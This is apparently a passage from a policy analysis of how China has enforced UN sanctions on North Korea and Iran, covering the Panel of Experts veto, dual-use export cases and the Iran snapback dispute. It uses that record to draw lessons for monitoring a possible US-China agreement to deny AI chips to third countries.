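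On 28 March, Russia vetoed the draft, China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Explaining its position, China backed an annual review and asked the Council to consider the draft on humanitarian relief that China had circulated in October 2021. Russia went further and said that the panel had stopped doing its job.

China's abstention fits two explanations. Beijing may have been willing to accept a panel that published less, in which case the American concessions had nearly worked. Or it may have wanted the panel gone and been content to let Russia take the blame. Because Russia's veto would end the panel however China voted, the abstention doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, China did not use its influence to save a panel it had helped create and had supported renewing in earlier years.

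### A monitor that China cannot block

The founders of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) designed it to do the panel's work without the Security Council. This removed China's power to obstruct the team, but also its reasons to cooperate.

| | Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Security Council mandate, renewed each year | Agreement among 11 governments |
| Members | Eight experts, including one from China | The United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries |
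| Publications | 20 reports from 2010 to 2024 | Three reports by September 2026, each on one theme |
| Main ways to stop a report | Objections inside the panel, delay at the UN, a veto of the mandate | A decision by the participating governments |

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gives accused governments some chance to respond. Before publishing its September 2026 report on North Korean workers, it sent advance notice to 35 countries, "nearly all" of those it named. It promised to print replies that contained new and substantive information, and offered to publicise the efforts of countries that investigated or sent workers home. Governments therefore have some reason to answer with facts, since a bare denial would not be printed.

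China, which hosts more of these workers than any other country, did not respond publicly right away. The report came out on 16 September 2026, and the published transcripts of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conferences on 17 and 18 September contain no questions or comments about it. Beijing may have responded through diplomatic channels. The loudest protest came from North Korea, which called the team an American-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*).

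The complaint that the team represents one side is partly right. Its members are the United States and countries closely aligned with it. The team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), attributes many of its findings only to "an MSMT participating state", so readers cannot check the intelligence or tell which government supplied it. Members also use the findings to punish people. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026) says that the sanctions imposed by the United States, Australia and the European Union in October 2026 "build on" the team's reporting. Beijing rejects sanctions that lack a Security Council mandate, so it might think that a Chinese company that answered the team's questions was helping to build an unlawful case against itself.

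Doubts about the team's standing extend beyond its targets. Security Council Report noted in 2026 that some Council members appeared to feel that the team lacked the authority of a body with a UN mandate. It suggested that the team could admit more countries and explain more about how it operates. Adding a few members from outside the American alliance system would make it harder to accuse the team of bias, but would probably not win over Beijing.

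But the findings can be accurate even if the team is biased. The panel also relied on intelligence from governments, and the value of satellite images or company records depends on what they show, whoever publishes them. If China believes the team is wrong about Chinese factories, it could publish its own count of North Korean workers.

### When China accepts outside scrutiny

China accepts some international inspectors. From 31 August to 5 September 2026, it hosted the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and diplomats from 12 countries, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said at its 7 September press conference. They visited sites in Jilin province where crews dig up and destroy chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there. They also stopped in Hunchun, the border city through which North Korean workers have entered China. The visit was easy for Beijing to accept, because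 it came by invitation and put pressure on Japan. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty behind the visit, is better evidence that China accepts inspectors, because it also allows routine inspections of chemical plants in member states, including China.

Beijing also supports independent UN officials when their task is to relax sanctions. In October 2026 its deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, urged Council members to respect the "professionalism and independence" of the official who handles requests to be taken off UN sanctions lists, and to give that official the necessary information, Xinhua reported in Chinese. China had not shown the same respect for the independence of the panel's experts.

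Beijing therefore seems to accept scrutiny under a treaty it has joined, by a body in which it has a say, when the rules are the same for everyone. It resists when investigators can accuse Chinese firms publicly and China's rivals can use the accusation to justify penalties.

### Designing a monitor for chips

A monitor for a chip agreement would have to report on Chinese chipmakers, brokers and data centres, so it would face the resistance the panel faced. The sanctions record suggests several ways to reduce that resistance, although the diplomats and analysts who described the record were not writing about chips.

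Washington could give up public reporting in return for access for inspectors. The panel relied on public embarrassment because it had no other way to apply pressure. Under a bilateral agreement, inspectors could report confidentially to both governments, and either could respond by suspending its own obligations. The American concession on the midterm report in 2024 followed similar reasoning, although it won only an abstention. If reports were confidential, however, independent researchers could no longer check the findings, and smaller countries would have to trust two powers with an interest in hiding their own failures.

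Neither government should be able to withhold a report from the other. China's 2024 request for committee approval suggests it might also ask for this power in a joint chip body. It would be safer to send the raw data to both governments at the same time and let them argue afterwards about what it means. The independent verification in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would partly do this.

A chip registry would also need fixed units from the first day. Converting between chips of different designs could cause a dispute like the one over tonnes and barrels. Scher and colleagues set their limit at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, so the parties would have to agree how many Huawei chips equal one H100, and the answer can vary with the task. If the agreement left this to a committee that decides by consensus, either side could block any finding of a violation. An annex could list the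 value of each chip model and provide a default formula for new ones. It could also specify serial numbers and the languages for company names, so that nobody could reject an inquiry on the grounds that Beijing once gave the panel.

The 2022 vote shows the risk of relying on promises to act later. If the parties agree that a certain number of missing chips should lead to tighter controls, those controls should take effect automatically unless both governments agree to stop them. The monitor's mandate should last as long as the agreement does, so that neither side could end the monitoring while leaving the bans in place, as Russia's veto did in 2024. A government that shut out the inspectors would then also release its rival from the deal.

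Beijing has said little publicly about what monitoring it would accept. Asked in September 2026 about reported talks with the United States on AI safety risks, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that the two countries "maintain communication on AI". China would almost certainly insist that inspectors have the same rights in both countries. Washington might also find that hard to accept, since foreign officials would be asking about the customers of American chip companies, and the United States answered only two of the panel's seven requests.

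## Missile parts, chemicals and electronics: the goods most like AI chips

AI chips have more in common with missile components than with coal. If China polices weapons-related goods more strictly than bulk trade, it would enforce a chip agreement better than its record on coal and fuel suggests. The evidence for stricter policing is mixed. China has detailed export rules for such goods, and its border officers sometimes seize them. But when other governments have named Chinese suppliers, Beijing has usually rejected the accusation, and several of the suppliers seem to have kept selling.

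### Why the control lists came late

After several of the UN resolutions, China published a list of dual-use items that its companies could no longer sell to North Korea (Niu gives the dates).

| Resolution | Adopted | Chinese dual-use list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2087 | 22 January 2013 | 23 September 2013 | 8 months |
| 2094 | 7 March 2013 | 23 September 2013 (same list) | 6½ months |
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 14 June 2016 | 3½ months |
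| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 25 January 2017 | just under 2 months |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | 5 February 2018 | 6 months |

A dual-use list is harder to write than a notice banning coal, which only has to name coal. The list has to distinguish, for example, machine tools precise enough to make missile parts from those that aren't. As many as five agencies, including the atomic energy authority, may have to agree on which items to include.

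Reluctance explains the delay less well, because the list for resolution 2371 took six months while China was enforcing the coal and fuel bans most strictly. China already had export regulations for missile technology, nuclear items and sensitive chemicals, so the delay mattered for items that only the new list named. A buyer had months to order those items.

### Trucks for timber

A list also does little good if the seller believes whatever the buyer declares. In April 2012 North Korea paraded missiles on six large vehicles. According to The Washington Times (2013), the UN's Panel of Experts found that the vehicles' fenders, exhaust systems, fuel tanks and tyres exactly matched those of a Chinese model, the WS51200. The Chinese state wholly owns the manufacturer. Daily NK's *UN Accuses North Korea of Lumber Lies* reports that an affiliate of North Korea's forestry ministry had bought the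 vehicles for about $4.9 million, or more than $800,000 each.

The UN had banned supplies for North Korea's missile programme since 2006. The ban clearly applied to a missile launcher but much less clearly to a lumber truck, so China's defence depended on the buyer's certificate. Chinese officials also told the UN that the trucks could not be used to transport missiles. Whether they meant that the trucks were physically unsuitable or that the buyer had promised not to use them this way, the parade had already shown the trucks carrying missiles.

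An annex to the UN Panel of Experts (2013) report reproduces the manufacturer's announcement of a sale of these vehicles. This supports the view that North Korea deceived the seller, because a company with something to hide would be unlikely to announce the sale. But a forestry ministry paying this much for lumber trucks should have prompted questions, and someone could have checked the trucks after delivery. Neither news account mentions a penalty for the manufacturer. Chips would raise the same problem, since a buyer can describe a large cluster as a university computer centre and the hardware would look the same.

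### Two suppliers that Beijing seems to have punished

China's most public action against a supplier targeted Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company on the North Korean border. The Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the 'gloves are off'* reports that the company once handled an estimated 20% of North Korea's trade with China. Researchers in South Korea and the United States said its exports included materials that can be used to make nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*.

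In September 2016, Liaoning provincial police said they suspected the company of "serious economic crimes", a statement that VOA (2016) called unusually explicit for Beijing. Barack Obama had just urged Xi Jinping to enforce the sanctions more strictly (Astro Awani), and North Korea had carried out a nuclear test on 9 September. American pressure and Chinese anger at the test could each explain the timing.

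The US Department of Justice then charged the company's chairwoman, Ma Xiaohong, and three colleagues. It alleged that from 2009 to 2015 they used front companies with accounts at Chinese banks to make dollar payments that broke American sanctions. The North Korean bank they allegedly worked with had ties to North Korea's main arms dealer. UN bans on weapons-related goods applied throughout these years, but the charges concerned payments and do not establish what goods Hongxiang shipped.

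Katzeff Silberstein relayed a Daily NK report, citing a source, that police had arrested Ma and were questioning her about smuggling banned military goods. The known consequences were milder. Myers (2018) found that the authorities had frozen Ma's shares in her main company, along with her colleagues' shares, but had later released her colleagues' shares. The government said it was still investigating "economic crimes" but had "not yet found evidence" that Hongxiang was directly involved in developing nuclear missiles. In July 2019 US officials believed that all four executives were in China, according to Taipei Times (2019). A charge of economic crimes lets Beijing punish a trader without admitting that anyone broke a UN ban on Chinese soil.

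Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, sold missile parts and materials to Iran for years before China did anything that outsiders could detect. According to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023), his companies supplied gyroscopes and accelerometers, which help guide missiles, as well as graphite, high-strength steel and aluminium alloy, from 2006 until at least 2014. Some of the alleged buyers were Iranian defence companies under UN sanctions.

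American prosecutors charged Li in 2009 and again in 2014, when the US government also seized nearly $7 million from his front companies. RFE/RL reported that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the 2014 charges and objected to the use of American law against Chinese companies. That objection fits China's view of unilateral sanctions, but it does not address the accusation that Li supplied companies on a UN list.

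China may have jailed Li in about 2019, though the evidence is circumstantial. A neighbour told the makers of a 2023 German documentary that Li was in jail, Li's older brother told them he could not reach him, and American officials who had often spoken about Li stopped doing so. If Beijing did jail him, it did not shut down his business. In 2023 American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with helping to sell Iran a heat-resistant graphite for rocket nozzles and nose tips between March 2019 and September 2022. UN restrictions on missile goods for Iran were still in force during that period and expired in 2023.

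The graphite came from Sinotech Dalian, which has an 80,000-square-metre factory and a website advertising its products. Li's younger brother owns 76% of the company. The film crew found the factory deserted in August 2021, but a satellite image from October showed a truck beside the warehouse, and Chinese company records listed the firm as active in 2023. Krzyzaniak concludes that it was probably still operating. A large factory controlled by the same family is much easier to find than a broker who works from a rented flat. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, accuses China of acting slowly against both Li's associates and the network.

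### A Beijing office that stayed open

In July 2024 the United States sanctioned six people and five companies in China for helping North Korea's missile and space programmes (Radio Free Asia, *US sanctions China-based individuals, entities over North Korea support*). The US Treasury said that Shi Qianpei, a Chinese citizen, had obtained electronics and metal sheets for Choe Chol Min, a North Korean agent in Beijing, and was still filling orders in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2024). If so, the sales broke the UN bans on missile-related goods and metals.

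A few days after the announcement, an AFP journalist visited one of the companies, Beijing Sanshunda Electronics, and found staff at work in its office. Walsh's *US sanctions grapple with China's murky North Korea networks* also describes a phone call from a man who said he was a North Korean living in Beijing and a friend of Choe. He offered to arrange a meeting, then said that Choe had declined. Choe still seemed to be within reach of a reporter a year after Washington sanctioned him, though a few days is too short a time to judge China's response to the new sanctions.

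The Chinese foreign ministry answered that China "always conscientiously implements" UN resolutions. Han Dejian, who owns one of the companies, denied any business with North Korea. He said that ordinary people used his metal sheets for floors and walls, and that the company did not export and had no bank accounts abroad. WTTL notes that the US State Department had sanctioned him two months earlier. If Han was telling the truth about his accounts, US sanctions could barely affect him, and only Chinese authorities could have stopped him if he was guilty. The same would be true of a small Chinese chip dealer who sold only for yuan.

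### Chemicals and components for Iran

A company can also supply a missile programme with an ingredient that no UN list clearly covers. Sodium perchlorate is a raw material for ammonium perchlorate, a main component of solid rocket fuel. In early 2025 two Iranian ships carried about 1,000 tonnes of it from China to Iran. gCaptain cites a European intelligence estimate that this was enough for 200 to 260 ballistic missiles. Another 2,000 tonnes arrived that autumn, after Iran's 12-day war with Israel. *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles* (Yan, 2026) reports that four more ships believed to be carrying sodium perchlorate from the Chinese port of Zhuhai docked in Iran during the war that began in February 2026.

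No UN ban applied to the first cargo, because the missile restrictions had expired and European governments had not yet declared the older sanctions restored. China rejects the revival of those sanctions. Even under them, the chemical "appears to fall beyond the ban", according to Iran International's *Iran steps up imports of missile fuel precursor from China* (2025). Sharifi's *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile* makes the same point.

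China could have stopped the cargoes under its own Export Control Law, and it had the chance to see them. The Diplomat (2025) traced the first one through a warehouse for dangerous goods in Taicang, where workers inspected and boxed the chemical before loading. In April 2025 the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies for supplying the trade. The Maritime Executive names five of them, so Beijing knew whom to question before the larger autumn shipments. According to The Jerusalem Post, China replied that Washington overstates dual-use and commercial trade. China may have broken no UN rule here. But a partner in chip denial would need to ask what a product is for, because buyers could turn to chips just below the agreed performance limit.

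#### Electronics and engines

*Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Chinese companies sell electronics, engines and other components that weapons experts believe end up in Iranian drones and missiles. In July 2024 the United States sanctioned a network in Iran, China and Hong Kong for buying accelerometers and gyroscopes, according to *United States designates individuals and entities that procure components* (Willkie, 2024). Li Fangwei allegedly sold Iran the same two components years earlier.

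The largest body of evidence is Iranian import records, which The Wall Street Journal used to count about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use components from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026, or roughly 50 a week. The components included GPS devices, electric motors and aircraft engine parts, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* (2026).

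*Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (Finch, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a separate Reuters investigation, traced at least $2 billion of imports since January 2025 to a network of more than 5,000 Iranian military agencies. One agency bought rocket propellants, explosives, weapons components and heavy trucks, and the records list China, Russia and Germany as the origin of much of what it bought.

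The reporters could cross-check only some of these records, and they relied partly on documents from a website whose operators are unknown to identify some of the military units. A country of origin shows where a product came from, not who shipped it or whether a government approved. German origin, for example, would not show that the German government is arming Iran. The Iranian paperwork marked nearly all the goods as military equipment, but the Chinese export papers may have described them differently. Finch and colleagues also found no sign that Western governments had sanctioned any of the numbered agencies, so a careful Chinese exporter who checked a sanctions list might not have found them.

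These caveats excuse individual exporters more than they excuse the Chinese government. By late April 2026 the Iranian airline Mahan Air was flying from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to Tehran about 27 times a week, up from four in early March. American sanctions on the airline do not bind China, but Chinese customs could have inspected the cargo at three of the country's main airports. The Chinese government says it strictly controls exports of dual-use goods.

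Chinese help has also included skilled labour. In January 2026 five people from China installed precision-casting equipment at an Iranian factory whose owner makes engines, some of which have powered cruise missiles. This account comes from *Chinese experts installed machinery at Iranian factory run by US-sanctioned aerospace firm* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times based on company documents and three people with knowledge of the project. Reuters could not establish what the factory produced or whether it survived the war that started a month later. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was "unaware of the situation".

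Donald Trump warned Xi in September 2026 against helping Iran and received assurances that China would not. Yet according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly receiving dual-use components, military intelligence from China*, he had been reluctant to confront Beijing because he wanted to protect the relationship. When Reuters asked whether China was keeping its promise, an American official replied that nothing from any other country was helping Iran. The United States might likewise overlook Chinese violations of a chip agreement when it wants something else from Beijing.

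### Chips and the tools to make them

The accusation closest to AI chips concerns SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In March 2026 two senior American officials said that SMIC had begun sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military about a year earlier and had probably trained Iranians in its technology (Holland and Alper, *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*, Reuters, 2026). One official said there was "no reason to believe" the deliveries had stopped.

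China's foreign ministry called the report "false information", according to Ground News' *China's Top Chipmaker Has Supplied Chipmaking Tech to Iran Military*. The evidence is thin, since the officials spoke anonymously, a month into an American war with Iran, and did not say whether the tools were American. Holland and Alper's article cites no shipping records, so this accusation is weaker than the one about drone parts. The accusation also concerns tools that could make chips for any electronics, not AI processors.

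If the officials are right, though, the case would be stronger evidence against joint denial than any border smuggling, because SMIC is central to Beijing's plans for its own chip industry and the government would have great influence over it.

In the documented cases, AI chips are smuggled into China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia. Beijing has no reason to stop this trade, since it never accepted the American controls. But the brokers who bring chips in could also sell them onward, and once a chip has entered China illegally, its maker is unlikely to know where it goes next.

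The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran* describes a 2024 indictment accusing four people of sending American components to Iran through China and Hong Kong for the benefit of organisations linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. To enforce joint denial, China would have to police this kind of re-export for AI chips, even though it needs those chips at home.

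### Stricter than coal?

The outcomes vary more by country and by political moment than by type of good.

| Case | Did a UN ban apply? | Known Chinese response | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber trucks | Yes, if sold as launchers | Gave the UN the buyer's certificate | Unknown |
| Li Fangwei | Yes | Rejected US charges; possibly jailed him | Network allegedly active until 2022 |
| Dandong Hongxiang | Yes for weapons goods; cargo disputed | Police inquiry, frozen shares | Part of the business closed |
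| Beijing network | Yes | General statement of compliance | Office open days later |
| Sodium perchlorate | No at first; doubtful later | Said Washington overstates the trade | Larger shipments followed |
| Drone and missile parts for Iran | Disputed | Said it controls dual-use exports | Cargo flights increased |
| Chipmaking tools for Iran | Disputed | Called the report false | Unknown |

Part of one business closed and one man may have gone to prison, but none of these accounts records a Chinese conviction for breaking UN sanctions. China's 2017 suspension of North Korean coal imports was far more thorough. But the coal trade is easier to measure, whereas no public statistic shows how many gyroscopes leave China in a given month.

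The Dandong truck seizure that Hou described and the collapse of recorded electronics exports in 2018 suggest that officers at the North Korean border treat sensitive goods more strictly. The same does not hold for Iran, which is far from China's borders and whose missiles do not threaten China. This contrast fits the view that Beijing restrains proliferation when it feels endangered by it.

This suggests that if China agreed to deny AI chips to a country, it would probably block open sales there. It would be much less likely to pursue a Chinese broker unless the American president raised the case with Xi, as Obama did with sanctions enforcement shortly before the Hongxiang inquiry. No source draws this conclusion.

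### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders usually learn about a shipment because it got through. North Korea displayed the trucks at a parade, and Iranian customs recorded only goods that arrived. When a Chinese official refuses an export licence or a factory turns away a suspicious buyer, usually nobody announces it. The Dandong seizure is a rare case of a blocked shipment that became public. If China stopped 90 of every 100 attempts, the public record could still consist almost entirely of the ten that got through.

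The record also misses undetected smuggling, and the true amount of leakage could be higher or lower than it looks. American prosecutors need a connection to the United States, such as a dollar payment or an American component, so a Chinese supplier who sells Chinese goods for yuan is less likely to appear in an indictment.

Beijing's response after someone names a supplier is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many other shipments Beijing stopped. Even so, Beijing may punish people in secret, as it perhaps did with Li. China could correct the record by publishing how many licences it refuses and how many shipments it seizes. Investigators could also examine debris from Iranian and North Korean weapons. If new weapons contained only old Chinese parts or inferior substitutes, that would suggest Chinese controls were working.

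Iran's customs records offer a more immediate test of whether Beijing can control this trade when it chooses. The Wall Street Journal's count ends in June 2026, three months before Xi's assurance to Trump. A sharp fall in shipments from China in later records would show that it can. An Iranian official told Reuters in December that Chinese military assistance had continued, but gave no figures.

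## Iran: from voting for UN sanctions to denying that they exist

China now argues that there are no UN sanctions on Iran left to enforce, whereas it has never denied that the UN sanctions on North Korea bind it, even when ships carrying banned coal anchored off its ports. Until 2015 China voted for sanctions on Iran, then it helped to negotiate their removal, and since September 2025 it has refused to recognise their return.

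### 2006 to 2015: support at a price

Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* counts six Security Council resolutions in the original Iran sanctions regime, and China voted for all of them. Four imposed sanctions, while resolutions 1696 and 1835 only made or repeated demands.

| Resolution | Adopted | For, against, abstaining | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on sensitive nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; the 1737 Committee |
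| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | First travel bans; wider dual-use controls |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; cargo inspections; a Panel of Experts |

In return for these votes, China and Russia got weaker resolutions. Resolution 1737 asked states only to watch the travel of listed Iranians, while the European draft would have banned it. Russia pushed hardest for that change and also won an exemption for the nuclear power plant it was building at Bushehr.

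China's interests are easier to see in resolution 1929. The preamble mentions a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, but the binding paragraphs do not restrict the oil and gas trade. The arms ban covers only heavy weapons, such as tanks and combat aircraft. Iran's central bank appears only in the preamble, in a reminder to be vigilant.

Within two months, the United States and the European Union had adopted their own measures against investment in Iranian oil and gas, which suggests they wanted the Council to adopt similar ones. A year earlier, the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation had signed contracts to develop Iranian oil and gas fields. The Council negotiates in private, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the weakening was due to China and how much to Russia.

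China bargained before the vote and accepted limits on nuclear and missile goods once its energy trade was safe. In talks on chips, it would probably try to protect its commercial interests the same way, for example by asking for a threshold just above the performance of the chips Huawei hopes to export.

#### The Arak reactor

China's main practical task under the 2015 nuclear deal, the JCPOA, concerned an unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran's original design could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran agreed to remove the reactor's core, fill the core with concrete, and rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce far less plutonium.

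China and the United States co-chaired the working group on redesigning Iran's Arak reactor, and a Chinese state company signed a contract in 2017 to help with the work. When the United States left the JCPOA in 2018, Britain replaced it as co-chair and China stayed on. The redesigned reactor never started up, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

Arak is a rare case of Beijing and Washington jointly managing a technical limit on a third country's weapons options. It was also easy for China, because a Chinese company got paid work, Iran got a modern reactor, and China did not have to refuse anyone. Joint denial of chips would be harder because it would consist almost entirely of refusals.

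### 2016 to August 2025: expiring limits and legal oil

When the JCPOA took effect in January 2016, Resolution 2231 replaced the earlier sanctions with lighter ones, each with its own end date. Most of these required the Council's approval for particular sales.

| Measure | End date under resolution 2231 | Status since September 2025, according to France, Germany and the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
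| Limits on heavy arms sales to Iran and on Iranian arms exports | 18 October 2020 | Earlier bans restored |
| Travel bans | 18 October 2020 | Restored |
| Limits on missile-related goods | 18 October 2023 | Earlier bans restored |
| Asset freezes | 18 October 2023 | Restored |
| Limits on nuclear-related goods | 18 October 2025 | Earlier bans restored |
| Limits on buying Iranian oil | Never existed | None |

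China holds that none of these measures has applied since 18 October 2025. Even on the European reading, a company could sell Iran missile parts from October 2023 to September 2025 without breaking UN sanctions.

Buying Iranian oil has never breached a UN sanction, but it can bring penalties under American law. The United States began threatening foreign buyers and their banks with these penalties in 2012, lifted the threat under the JCPOA, restored it in 2018 and ended China's temporary exemption in May 2019.

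China kept buying Iranian oil, about 1.38 million barrels a day in 2025 according to the tanker-tracking firm Kpler. That was more than 80% of the oil Iran shipped and about 13% of China's seaborne oil imports. Chinese customs statistics have shown no Iranian crude since 2022, because traders declare other origins. Small independent refiners buy most of it, while the big state oil companies, which have more to lose in the United States, mostly avoid it. American penalties therefore seem to have changed who buys the oil more than how much China buys.

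These figures cover trade before the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and by late April the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

China gets about an eighth of its seaborne oil from Iran. This trade breaks no UN sanction, but it makes China less reliable in enforcing sanctions on Iran because it gives Beijing a strong reason not to offend its supplier.

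### How snapback works

The authors of resolution 2231 expected that Iran might break the deal and that Russia or China might then veto new sanctions. They designed a procedure in which a veto would not help:

1. A participant in the JCPOA notifies the Security Council that it believes another participant is guilty of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
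3. The Council votes on the proposal, which needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If no such resolution passes in time, the old sanctions apply again without any further decision.

Sedehi calls this a "reverse veto". Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the proposal, but none could block their return. China agreed in advance to give up its veto over their return when it voted for resolution 2231 in July 2015.

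France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) sent their notification on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, proposed the required resolution to keep the sanctions relief and put it to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the UN's meeting summary.

A week later, China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. China's delegate said the aim was "to get more time for diplomatic efforts", according to the UN. The draft failed by the same vote, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions. The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September, New York time, but governments disagree about whether they did.

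According to Security Council Report, an earlier Russian draft of this proposal would also have stopped the Council from considering the Iranian nuclear issue during the extension, which would have prevented the Europeans from using snapback. China and Russia dropped that clause after other members objected. The main Western complaint about the final version was that it still required nothing of Iran in return.

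### The European case

Britain argued in the Council that a notification from a participant is "all that is required" to start the process. The E3 did not have to prove their accusation, though they offered plenty of evidence. Their letter said Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of this, enriched to as much as 60%, were unaccounted for after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%. Iran was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had cut back international monitoring.

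The Europeans had offered to delay snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its stockpile and reopened talks with the United States. They say Iran did not take up the offer.

They also reject the claim that all of resolution 2231 has expired. According to Security Council Report (2025), they hold that only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions have lapsed, so the Secretary-General must still report on how states carry out the rest.

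### The case of China, Russia and Iran

China, Russia and Iran argue that the notification was void from the start. If they are right, the 30-day period never began, resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

Their best argument is that the E3 went to the Security Council without first completing the JCPOA's dispute procedure. Under paragraph 36, a complaint goes to a commission of the participants for 15 days and then to their foreign ministers for another 15. An advisory board may then take 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission has 5 days to consider. The agreement provides for a complaint to the Security Council only after these steps. According to Sedehi, the E3 opened the procedure in 2020 but never completed the later steps. The E3 had themselves used this argument against Iran, saying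 that it could not reduce its commitments before exhausting the procedure.

China, Russia and Iran also argue that the E3 broke the deal themselves by failing to give Iran the trade and finance it was promised once the United States left, and by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. Their joint letter quotes the International Court of Justice, which held in 1971 that a state that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Sedehi notes that the court has been wary of such "clean hands" arguments in later cases, and thinks this one would be stronger if it rested on good faith and reciprocity.

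Iran also accuses the Europeans of bad faith for going ahead even though it had agreed on 9 September to resume cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. But that agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

In June 2026 China's representative also argued that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on whether the E3 could use snapback, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

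### Which case is stronger

The text of resolution 2231 supports the European case better than China's. Paragraph 11 makes the trigger depend on what the complaining state "believes", and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's dispute procedure. China's argument about consensus is its weakest, because snapback was designed to work without it. Requiring agreement in the Council would give China and Russia back the veto they gave up in 2015.

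The argument about skipped steps is more serious. The JCPOA is an annex to the resolution, so it is reasonable to read the two together. Denying a state the right to use snapback also has a precedent. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback, and most Council members, including the E3, refused to recognise the attempt. The E3's position differs because they never left the deal, but having accepted that a state can lose this right, they could not easily argue that a participant's conduct never matters.

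The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans in practice. The UN's summary of a Council meeting in June 2026 records the Secretariat's view that the sanctions applied again from 27 September 2025, and the UN restored the 1737 Committee's website and sanctions list. Russia says this breached the Secretariat's duty of independence under Article 100 of the Charter. The Secretariat has no power to decide the legal question for member states, and no court automatically rules on such disputes.

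China's reading is therefore probably wrong, but a competent lawyer could hold it sincerely. Beijing set out its objections in a letter on 2 September 2025, before the sanctions were due to return, so it did not invent them later to excuse violations. But its reading also suits its interests in Iran. One test of China's sincerity would be whether it supported asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which either the Council or the General Assembly can request.

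### A committee without a chair

In the European view, the 1737 Committee has existed again since September 2025. According to Sedehi, it adopts a decision if no member objects within ten days, and it needs consensus even to set a meeting's agenda. China and Russia, which say the committee doesn't exist, can therefore block all of its work by objecting.

China and Russia cannot always stop the Council from discussing the sanctions, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting, which need only nine votes. On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the war, the United States used its turn as Council president to call a meeting on the committee's work. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost. Eleven members voted for the meeting, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

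*Security Council divided over sanctions* (Zhang, 2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, then told the Council that China "does not intend to comment on the work of the committee". The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that China and Russia were blocking the committee "because they want to protect their partner, Iran". According to Dawn, Fu replied that Washington was the "instigator" of the nuclear crisis and had attacked Iran during negotiations.

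The United States won the vote but could not deliver the committee's report, because China and Russia had objected to the draft. In April they also apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, and they rejected the UN's candidates for a new Panel of Experts on Iran. On 9 June the Council again voted 11 to 2, and another report was blocked. Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being, to fill what it called a vacuum in oversight.

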